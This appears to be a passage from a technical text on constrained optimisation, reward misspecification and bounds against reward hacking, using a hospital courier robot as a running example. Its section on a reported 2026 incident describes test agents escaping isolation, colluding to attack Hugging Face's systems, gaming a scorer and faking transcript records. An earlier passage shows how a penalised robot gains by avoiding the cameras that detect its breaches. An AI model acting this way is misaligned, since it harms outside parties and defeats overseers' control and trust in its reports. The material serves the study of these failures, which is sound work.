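If δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101, so a model has to become a hundred times as accurate to make planning safe about ten times as far ahead. At the safe horizon, each predicted return can be wrong by up to 1, so by the 2e bound a planner's regret could reach 2 when the model rates two policies as equal.

In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner's predicted returns were close to its actual returns when it swung up a two-part pendulum, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers think this was probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. Each new plan starts from the real state, so errors from earlier predictions do not accumulate. But replanning cannot undo irreversible damage, and a planner that looks only a short way ahead can miss damage that appears later, such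 as a vase breaking at the far end of a long conveyor belt.

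## Omitted constraints and the difference between optimal and safe

Enough benefit can outweigh an omitted drawback, but it can't make up for breaking a constraint, such as the hospital's ban on crossing the sterile corridor. We can therefore define an action as safe, or admissible, if it meets every constraint, including those that people have never stated but would insist on if asked.

By this definition, safety neither follows from optimality nor implies it. Route D has the highest score but is unsafe, while route A is safe but the slowest of the four. A robot switched off in a cupboard is also safe, unless the hospital requires a minimum number of deliveries.

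The definition depends on what people count as a constraint. Route C is safe because the hospital treats a blocked emergency door as a drawback that benefits can outweigh. A fire inspector would probably treat it as a constraint, and route C would then be unsafe.

### Why removing a constraint never lowers the top score

Let M be the set of actions on the optimiser's menu and K the subset that meets every constraint. The highest-scoring action in K is also in M, so

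highest score in M ≥ highest score in K.

Any action scoring above the highest score in K must therefore lie outside K. In the hospital, the highest-scoring admissible route is C, at 13 deliveries an hour. Route D scores 15, so it must break a rule. An engineer who didn't know about the sterile corridor could work this out if the lengths of the permitted corridors and the robot's top speed showed that no permitted route could exceed 13. A faulty timer could also produce a score of 15, so the engineer should check the measurement first.

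A score below the limit does not show that an action is safe. For example, a route that crossed the sterile corridor and then got stuck behind a queue might score only 11.

A stronger search is more likely to find a candidate that scores higher by breaking a rule. Suppose one candidate route in 1,000 breaks a rule and outscores every admissible route. A search that tries 10 random candidates has a 1 percent chance of finding such a route. With 100 candidates the chance is about 10 percent, and with 10,000 it is almost 100 percent. If the search finds one, it will rank it above every admissible route.

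If routes that break rules had the same distribution of scores as the others, the highest-scoring route would break a rule one time in 1,000, no matter how many routes the search tried. But people rarely forbid something unless someone gains by doing it, so breaking a real rule often raises the score.

### Budgets and multipliers

For sequences of decisions, the standard way to keep constraints apart from the score is a constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. At each step the agent receives a reward and, separately, incurs a cost. The problem is to find the policy π that

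maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero is a ban.

Suppose route C is closed, and the hospital now lets the robot spend up to 10 percent of its hours on route D. If the robot spends a share p on D and the rest on B, it makes 12 + 3p deliveries an hour. The best permitted share is p = 0.1, which gives 12.3 deliveries an hour. Always taking B gives only 12, and always taking D exceeds the limit. An ordinary finite decision process always has a best policy that does not randomise, but a constrained one may not.

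Many algorithms enforce the budget through a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on each unit of cost. They search for the policy that maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

raising λ when the policy exceeds the budget and lowering it when there is budget to spare. In the example, an hour on route D gains 3 deliveries and costs λ. The robot therefore always takes D if λ is below 3 and always takes B if λ is above 3. At exactly 3 it is indifferent.

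The hospital doesn't have to specify how many deliveries a crossing is worth, because the algorithm calculates this value from the budget. However, the algorithm may keep switching between the two pure policies. Its average over training can settle at 10 percent, but if the engineers stop at the wrong moment and install the latest policy, the robot will cross the sterile corridor all day.

### Penalties inside the score

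Engineers can instead subtract a fixed penalty from the score for each breach. The deduction of 2 from route D was too small, because a breach that gains 3 still raises the score by 1. The penalty must exceed the most that any breach can gain over the best admissible action. With route C closed, D gains 3 over B, so any penalty above 3 gives B the highest score. But if the robot later finds a shortcut through the sterile corridor that allows 20 deliveries an hour, the gain over B is 8 and a penalty of 4 is too small.

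The shape of the penalty matters when a breach can be small or large. Suppose the robot gains 3 for every metre it strays into a forbidden area. A penalty of more than 3 per metre keeps it out, but a penalty of k times the square of the distance never does, because the robot's score is highest 3/(2k) metres inside the area. That is 15 centimetres when k is 10 and 1.5 centimetres when k is 100.

An enormous penalty causes trouble if breaches can happen by accident. If the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of straying into the corridor in any hour of driving, a penalty of 4 million lowers its score by 400 an hour on average. Its deliveries add only 12, so it scores highest by never leaving the pharmacy.

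Imperfect detection weakens a penalty. If the hospital detects a breach with probability q, a penalty of k lowers the robot's expected reward by qk. When q is 0.1, deterring a breach that gains the robot 3 takes a penalty above 30. False alarms raise the required penalty further, because they also penalise a robot that obeys the rule. If an obedient robot is penalised 2 percent of the time, a breach raises the probability of a penalty by only 0.08, so the penalty must be above 3/0.08 = 37.5. If an obedient robot is penalised as often as one that breaches the rule, no penalty can deter a breach.

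The robot may also be able to change q. A penalty of 40 is enough to deter a breach when q is 0.1 and there are no false alarms, because the expected penalty is 4. If the robot can halve q by keeping away from the cameras, the expected penalty falls to 2 and a breach again raises its expected score. A larger penalty increases the benefit of avoiding the cameras, so it can encourage concealment.

### Averages and rare losses

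The option with the highest expected return can still carry a risk of rare disaster. Suppose option A returns 10 every time, but each use also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, so its mean return is 10 − 5 = 5. Option B always returns 4. A system that maximises expected return chooses A. Over 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

If only money is at stake, A may still be the sensible choice. Over 1,000 uses, B earns 4,000, while A earns 10,000 with no losses, 5,000 with one and nothing with two. A has at most one loss about 74 percent of the time, so it usually earns more than B.

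The answer changes if the first loss bankrupts the owner and ends the business. Option A then lasts for about 632 uses on average and earns about 3,160, less than B. An optimiser that scored all 1,000 uses as one plan would choose B, but one that scored each use separately would still choose A. Expected return is an adequate criterion here, as long as it is calculated over all 1,000 uses rather than one at a time.

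If the loss is a patient's life, the hospital may refuse to trade it against any number of deliveries. It can instead set a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad outcome. The limit cannot be zero, because almost every useful action carries some risk. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per use rules out A. The hospital must also say what period the limit covers. To keep the chance of any loss over 1,000 uses to 1 percent, the risk per use must be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

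A chance constraint doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so a loss of 5,000 and a loss of 5 million count the same if both exceed it. Conditional value at risk accounts for size by averaging the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 percent. In 1,000 typical uses of A, the worst 1 percent are ten uses, one of which brings the loss of 5,000, so the average is 10 − 500 = −490.

| Criterion | Option A | Option B | Preferred |
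|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 4 | A |
| Chance of a loss per use | 0.1% | 0 | B |
| Average of the worst 10% | −40 | 4 | B |
| Average of the worst 1% | −490 | 4 | B |

Both measures require estimating how often the loss occurs, which is hard when the loss is rare. In 1,000 trials of A, someone would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no loss. If they saw none, they would estimate A's value at 10 by every measure.

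### Whether a reward can express a constraint

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that a suitable reward can express any goal. This reward is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

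To see why, suppose the courier now passes two junctions on every trip, and the hospital wants it to turn the same way at both. A Markov reward scores the two turns separately. The two permitted policies (left-left and right-right) together use each of the four possible turns once. The two forbidden policies do too, so both pairs have the same total score. The permitted policies therefore cannot both outscore the forbidden ones.

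Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a reward for a task in a known finite environment or report that none exists. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. This suggests the problem is not confined to contrived cases. But random sets of policies look little like the rules people impose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real rules are affected.

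The junction problem disappears if the robot remembers its first turn. The state at the second junction then includes that turn, and the engineers can penalise a change of side. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, generalise this solution. They start from a person's preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. If those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory, a utility function u represents them. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility it brings:

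reward = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, the agent may have to remember everything that has happened. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a Markov reward. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount that depends only on that step.

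Some constraints break the first four axioms, so memory does not help. Under the axiom of independence, a preference between X and Y should not change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option. Suppose the hospital allows at most a 1 percent risk of an accident. Plan X is fast and has a 1 percent risk, while plan Y is slow and has none, so the hospital prefers X. Now suppose a broken lift forces the robot to use plan Z, which has a 2 percent risk, half the time. Using X the rest of the time gives an overall risk of 1.5 percent, which exceeds the limit, while using Y gives 1 percent. The hospital must now prefer Y, which violates independence because X and Y were both mixed with Z in the same proportion.

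Someone who accepts the axiom could reply that the hospital should put a price on accidents instead of limiting their probability. That would make its choices more consistent, but managers who cannot agree on a price may still agree on a limit.

One objective that Skalse and Abate (2024) study in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* is to maximise one reward while keeping the expected return on another above a threshold. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single Markov reward ranks all policies as this objective does, because a single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of the two original rewards.

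The corridor budget illustrates the result. The policy improves as the robot's share of hours on route D rises from zero to 10 percent, then becomes unacceptable above that. The expected return on any Markov reward changes at a constant rate as the share rises, so it cannot go up and then down. The most a reward can do for the 10 percent policy is make it tie with the others.

A strict ban is easier to express, as long as the search finds the maximum. Any penalty above 3 makes always taking route B the best policy. But suppose the hospital also ranks every policy that never enters the sterile corridor above every policy that sometimes does. Then always taking route A, at 10 deliveries, must rank above taking B but spending one hour in 1,000 on D, at 12.003. That requires a penalty above 2,003. If the robot spends only one hour in a million on D, the penalty must be above 2 million. The required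 penalty grows without limit as the time on D shrinks, so no finite penalty ranks all the policies correctly. Skalse and Abate treat this case as one where no policy meets the constraint, which is a slip, because a policy that never enters the corridor meets it.

The order in which a reward ranks policies matters when the search may stop short of the maximum. With a penalty of 100, the policy that takes D for one hour in 1,000 still scores 11.9, well above the perfectly safe route A. For this reason, Skalse and Abate judge a reward by how it ranks all policies. A weaker test is whether the reward makes one chosen policy optimal. They find that some Markov reward passes this test for any policy that is deterministic and does not depend on history.

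They prove a similar limit for risk aversion. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of events the same way, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to, for example, the logarithm of the original return. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward cannot reflect unless the state records it.

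Rules about what an agent must remain able to do raise another difficulty. The hospital might require that the robot can always get back to its charger. For a given floor plan, the engineers can list and penalise every position from which the robot can't reach the charger, but a newly locked door would change the list. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward for such a rule exists in each environment, but that no single reward works in all of them unless the rule doesn't really depend on the environment.

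One proposed remedy is to stop relying on a single reward. Some existing algorithms maximise one reward subject to a threshold on another, and others limit risk or preserve options. These algorithms can enforce only the constraints that someone has given them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation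 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, but the scorer did not enforce this restriction. METR reports that the agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags and could have passed by submitting them. The isolated environment was supposed to prevent attacks on outside systems, but it failed.

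The agents didn't know the scorer was so lenient. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag, so many looked for ways to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate. At least 20 percent of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small faked entries. Like the robot that avoids the cameras, the agents had a reason to hide a breach because they expected a penalty for it.

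Submitting the flags would have earned full marks with far less effort than attacking Hugging Face, so the attack was not optimal even by the declared score. The agents broke the most serious constraint while searching for a way to score well, before most of them had submitted anything. Checking only the final answer would have missed this, so constraints must also apply to what an agent does during the search.

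Many of the tasks could not be solved by the permitted route. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that this was true of 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. An agent that follows the rules must fail such a task, so any pass shows that the agent broke them. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. If at least 30 percent were impossible by the permitted route, some of the correct answers to the other 700 must have come from forbidden routes. Alternatively, the estimate may be too high. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on their message board, and agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

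Accounts of the agents' motive differ, though in each the agents wanted a passing score. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report also describes them as trying to find solutions online. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little use for a legitimate solution, but they hoped records of other runs would show them how to get past the check.

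METR's account of the motive has more detailed published evidence, including the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

The transcripts that METR quotes show that many agents knew the attack was outside their task, although Fortune suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

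OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one case from OpenAI's technical report, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden software library but found a way to copy it, and received a positive reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack.

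In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the models with the instructions and software used in its Codex product could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, so telling a model about a constraint may help even when the score ignores it. But the experiments changed the instructions and software together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

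## Guarantees from limited optimisation

A hospital that doesn't trust its robot's score at the maximum may still want to know whether a new policy is better than its current one. Improvement is a weaker claim than optimality, and it can be true when the ranking premise fails. Arguments for improvement rely on a baseline policy, whose behaviour people already know, and a limit on how far the search can move from it. They differ in how they measure that distance and in what they assume about the proxy.

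### Curves that rise and then fall

The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton is the standard demonstration that true quality can rise and then fall as optimisation continues. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold standard" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score throughout.

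They measured distance from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

which is zero when the new policy π and the baseline π₀ are identical. For example, generating 100 answers and keeping the one with the highest score gives a KL of about 3.6. With d as the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score fitted these curves:

best of n answers: d(α − βd)
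reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly it wears off. Each method and proxy has its own fitted values. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the best of n answers gives a peak gain of 1 at d = 2, or about 150 answers. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. The decline was gentler for larger reward models and for those trained on more data. The formulas describe measured curves, so developers need some measurements of true quality to find the peak for a new proxy.

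Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a similar arrangement, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Unrestrained optimisation reduced the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train a language model directly on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. Such experiments therefore measure when two reward models diverge, which might be earlier or later than people would notice a decline.

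A decline in true return is common but far from universal, which fits the mixed results of Pan and colleagues' older experiments. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for declines in 30,400 cases in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They drew a true reward at random and made proxies by mixing it with a second random reward in varying proportions. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it does not estimate how often an engineer's proxy will fail.

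### Why the true return turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline geometrically. In a finite environment, the visit-count points of all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Because return is linear in visit counts, the proxy return rises fastest in the same direction everywhere. An optimiser that starts inside the polytope can follow that direction until it hits a face. It must then move along the face, which may lower the true return while still raising the proxy return.

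The hospital's courier robot is a two-dimensional example. Suppose a ward trip takes 20 minutes, a desk trip takes 10, and the desk never needs more than 4 parcels an hour. Each trip adds 1 to the score, but the hospital values a ward trip at 3 and a desk trip at 1. The robot starts with one trip of each kind per hour and is idle for the other half hour.

| Stage | Ward trips | Desk trips | Score | Worth to the hospital |
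|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| No idle time left | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Highest score | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

At first the robot adds trips of both kinds, and the score and the worth rise together. Once the hour is full, the robot can raise the score only by replacing a ward trip with two desk trips, which adds 1 to the score and takes 1 from the worth.

To decide when to stop, the engineers need an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, ignoring differences that don't affect how policies rank. Suppose the optimiser is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. If φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, no true reward within the limit can fall. If it is more, at least one can. The proxy return rises by ‖R₂‖ cos φ for each unit of distance, where ‖R₂‖ is the length of the proxy reward, so the rule is to stop before the first step on which

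(rise in proxy return) / (distance moved) < ‖R₂‖ sin θ.

In the example, the angle between the score, (1, 1), and the hospital's values, (3, 1), is 26.6 degrees, which gives a threshold of 0.63. The score rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch, but by only 0.45 on the second. The rule stops the robot at two trips of each kind. It does not find the best policy, which is three ward trips and no desk trips, worth 9.

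The rule guards against a decline for every possible true reward within the angle, so it can stop too soon. If the hospital valued desk trips at 3 and ward trips at 1, the angle would be the same, but stopping at two trips of each kind would be worth 8, while continuing would be worth 13. In the experiments, the rule prevented a decline in every case but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

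Those experiments also gave the stopping rule the correct angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate it from a sample of expensive expert judgements. Developers who overestimate the angle stop earlier than necessary, while those who underestimate it lose the guarantee, and the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

### Penalties on KL divergence

Developers who train language models on a reward model often subtract a penalty of β × KL(π‖π₀) from the average score. The best policy under this objective multiplies the baseline probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

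The penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Let the score again be V + X, value plus error. The factor e^((V+X)/β) then splits into e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second part doesn't affect the distribution of V, so V is distributed as if the developers had optimised value directly with the same β. Reducing β therefore never lowers the average value. Kwa and colleagues use this idea in a theorem that the average value grows without limit as β goes to zero, if V has no upper limit. They state the theorem for all light tails, but it needs tails that shrink faster than every exponential. With an exponential tail, the average score can outgrow the penalty once β is small, and then no best policy exists.

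The KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the baseline's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1, and very high scores are entirely due to error. One baseline output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time and otherwise copies the baseline raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the baseline of only 0.15. A second policy that produces outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, and otherwise copies the baseline, raises the average by about the same amount with a KL divergence of just 0.0003. Neither policy is more valuable than the baseline, because the extra score comes entirely from error.

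Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed baseline, with any target for the average score and any KL above zero. A second theorem extends the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. A third shows that when scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average score. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), each of the two policies above would have a KL of about 10.

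These theorems show that bad policies with a low KL exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a weaker penalty would more likely raise both the score and the KL, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. Once a policy exploits an error some of the time, making each exploit more extreme may raise the score without increasing the KL, whereas producing better answers does increase it. They think value would then probably stay close to the baseline's, but they don't prove this.

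Their search of the Starling reward model found no exploit of this kind that raised the score much at a low KL divergence. If a policy gave the highest-scoring string from the search in 1 percent of its responses, its KL divergence would be 13.35 and its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

Capping the scores removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades shares. If its reward stops falling beyond a certain loss, a ruinous loss is penalised no more than a large one.

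### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues replace KL with the chi-squared divergence. Let μ and μ₀ be the visit counts of the new policy and the baseline, each scaled to add up to 1. Then

χ² = Σ μ₀ × (μ/μ₀ − 1)².

If a policy keeps a fraction q of the baseline's behaviour and drops the rest, its χ² is 1/q − 1. Keeping half gives 1, keeping a fifth gives 4, and keeping 1 percent gives 99.

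Chi-squared divergence is much stricter than KL about rare actions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares how far each lets a policy raise the probability of an action that the baseline takes with a small probability δ. For a fixed limit, the highest allowed probability shrinks like √δ under chi-squared, but only like 1/log(1/δ) under KL. For an action that the baseline takes once in a million times, a limit of 1 allows a probability of about 0.1 percent under chi-squared and about 9.5 percent under KL.

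A small chi-squared divergence also rules out a large score gain in the heavy-tailed example, because a policy's average score can exceed the baseline's by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the baseline's scores. In that example the standard deviation is about 0.87, so a gain of 15 requires a χ² of at least 300. If the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite, χ² no longer limits the gain.

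The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions that the baseline visits. To derive it, rescale both rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the baseline. Call the rescaled true reward T and the rescaled proxy P. The proxy then splits into a part along the true reward and a remainder:

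P = rT + √(1 − r²) × Z,

where Z is uncorrelated with T and also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now average both sides over the new policy's visits. Since all three quantities average zero under the baseline, the new averages are gains over it:

proxy gain = r × true gain + √(1 − r²) × (average of Z).

The danger is that most of the proxy gain comes from Z. The average of Z is Σ μ₀ × (μ/μ₀ − 1) × Z, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most √χ². Rearranging gives

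true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

If r is 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 has a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. A policy with a proxy gain of 1.0 and a χ² of 4 has a lower bound of (1.0 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so it may be worse than the baseline despite its higher proxy gain.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve the bound by finding the worst true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy. Writing g for the proxy gain, they obtain

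true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Under the newer bound, the first policy's guaranteed gain rises from 0.375 to 0.46, and the second policy's bound rises from −0.25 to −0.24. But the older and newer bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, when g exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ². The newer bound therefore guarantees larger gains for some policies, but only for those the older bound already showed to be improvements. The condition on g is a version of the stopping rule above, where r is the cosine of the angle between the rewards and √χ² is the distance moved.

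The guarantee runs out quickly as selection gets stronger. Suppose a policy makes a single choice, the baseline's proxy scores are normally distributed, and the new policy samples from the baseline's highest-scoring actions. With r = 0.8, the newer bound gives the following gains, in standard deviations:

| Share of actions kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
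|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Top fifth | 4 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 1.12 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.75 | None (−0.06) | 1.40 |
| Top 1 percent | 99 | 2.67 | None (−3.62) | 2.13 |

The last column shows how pessimistic the bound can be. In the jointly normal case, stronger selection keeps helping well past the point where the guarantee stops holding. But someone who knows only the correlation can't rule out the worse cases.

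### Tests of the chi-squared penalty

One way to use the bound is to maximise the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The baseline's proxy gain and χ² are both zero, so the policy that maximises the bound can't be worse than the baseline, provided that r is correct and the search finds that policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewards a high average speed, and an unrestrained policy learns to block the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway flows freely. The pandemic proxy omits the political consequences of restrictions, and in the glucose proxy the cost of insulin is weighted more heavily than the patient's health. In the fourth, a robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. The fifth uses the language model described earlier.

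The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

| Environment | Baseline | No penalty | KL on action probabilities | Chi-squared on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
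| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The chi-squared penalty beat the baseline in all five tests. It achieved about 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose simulation, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic simulation.

Much of its advantage comes from penalising changes in visit counts instead of changes in action probabilities. Small changes in action can add up over a long task. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Suppose a robot's chance of entering a dead end rises from 0.1 to 1 percent per step. The KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities is only 0.014 at each step, but over 100 steps the chance of getting stuck rises from about 10 to 63 percent. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single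 reply.

The evidence that chi-squared is better than KL is weaker. For the language model, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27. In the pandemic simulation, a version of KL that penalised only the states visited scored −10.24, better than any chi-squared version. All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers could not select in practice. But Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice might matter less.

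Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. In the same five environments, their method remained competitive with Laidlaw's on the true reward and had better worst-case returns, as expected since it optimises for them. These worst-case returns depend on an assumed correlation, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Assuming a higher correlation raises the calculated guarantee for any policy with a positive proxy gain, so a high guarantee is not evidence that the assumed correlation is correct.

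Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the original method, which estimates χ² with a neural network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the baseline's. In the original experiments, that network had too little training, and some policies visited states and actions that the baseline never reached. The correlation does not constrain rewards there, so the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Training the network for longer greatly reduced those visits. Liu and colleagues excluded any remaining runs with such visits from their worst-case return calculations and reported how common the visits were.

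In another version, they assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This rules out many implausible rewards and shows which weights would do the most damage. The advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

### Imitating what succeeded

Some training methods stay close to a baseline without an explicit penalty. In one such method, developers record many attempts by the current policy, keep the successful ones, and train a new policy to imitate them. Russo proves that exact imitation never lowers the chance of success. At every state, the resulting change in the policy is also, to a first approximation, the best one within a chi-squared limit that the data automatically determine.

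Suppose the courier uses two corridors equally often, and succeeds 90 percent of the time in one and 30 percent in the other. Its overall success rate is 60 percent. Three quarters of the successful trips use the better corridor, so the new policy uses it three quarters of the time and succeeds on 75 percent of trips, a relative improvement of 25 percent. The χ² between the two policies is also 0.25. Russo shows that these two numbers are always equal for a single choice, so developers can estimate the improvement from how much the policy changed, without running it again.

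The improvement can be tiny. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and a round of imitation raises the success rate only from 50 to 50.005 percent.

The guarantee covers only the developers' definition of success. They often count an attempt as successful if its score passes a threshold, which is a proxy for a high average score. Suppose one corridor always allows 8 deliveries an hour, while the other allows 4 or 10 with equal probability. A robot that uses both equally averages 7.5. With a threshold of 7, it learns to prefer the steady corridor and improves to about 7.7. With a threshold of 9, only the erratic corridor can produce a success, so the robot learns to use it every time and its average falls to 7. Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions. Moderately high thresholds helped more than imitating in proportion to the score,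 but very high ones favoured erratic actions and left the policy worse than the baseline.

### Quantilizers

The guarantees so far require some knowledge of how the proxy relates to the intended objective, but Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantilizer does not. It ranks the baseline's actions by proxy score and samples from the top fraction q, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. With q = 0.01, it behaves as the baseline does in its highest-scoring 1 percent of cases.

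No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. If harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ π(a) × harm(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) × harm(a).

If the baseline causes harm once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. The worst case occurs when every harmful action is in the top 1 percent. A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline, and this 1/q is the same kind of limit as C in the discussion of coverage.

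The guarantee is useful only if the baseline is itself safe. If the baseline causes harm in 1 percent of choices, the bound for q = 0.01 is 100 percent, which gives no protection. The baseline is the policy the quantilizer actually samples from, so if a hospital's software samples from a model trained to imitate careful human couriers, the bound depends on the model's harm rate rather than the couriers', even if the hospital has excellent records of their work.

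Repeated choices weaken the protection further. Over 10,000 choices, a baseline that causes harm once in a million choices has a 1 percent chance of causing harm at least once, while a quantilizer that causes harm at its limit of once in 10,000 choices has a 63 percent chance.

Harm that takes several steps can increase by a factor of more than 1/q. Suppose the robot leaves its medicine drawer unlocked on one trip in 1,000 and, independently, stops in a public corridor on one trip in 1,000. A theft is possible only when both happen on the same trip, or once in a million trips. If both actions have high scores and the robot quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.01, each can rise to one trip in ten. A theft is then possible on one trip in 100, which is 10,000 times as often.

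The robot could instead quantilize a whole day's plan, so that the factor of 100 applies to the entire day. But this gives up most of the gain in score. If a day consists of 100 independent trips with normally distributed scores, the top 1 percent of days beat the average by only 0.27 standard deviations per trip, compared with 2.67 when the robot selects from the top 1 percent of actions on each trip.

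### Errors that do no harm in training

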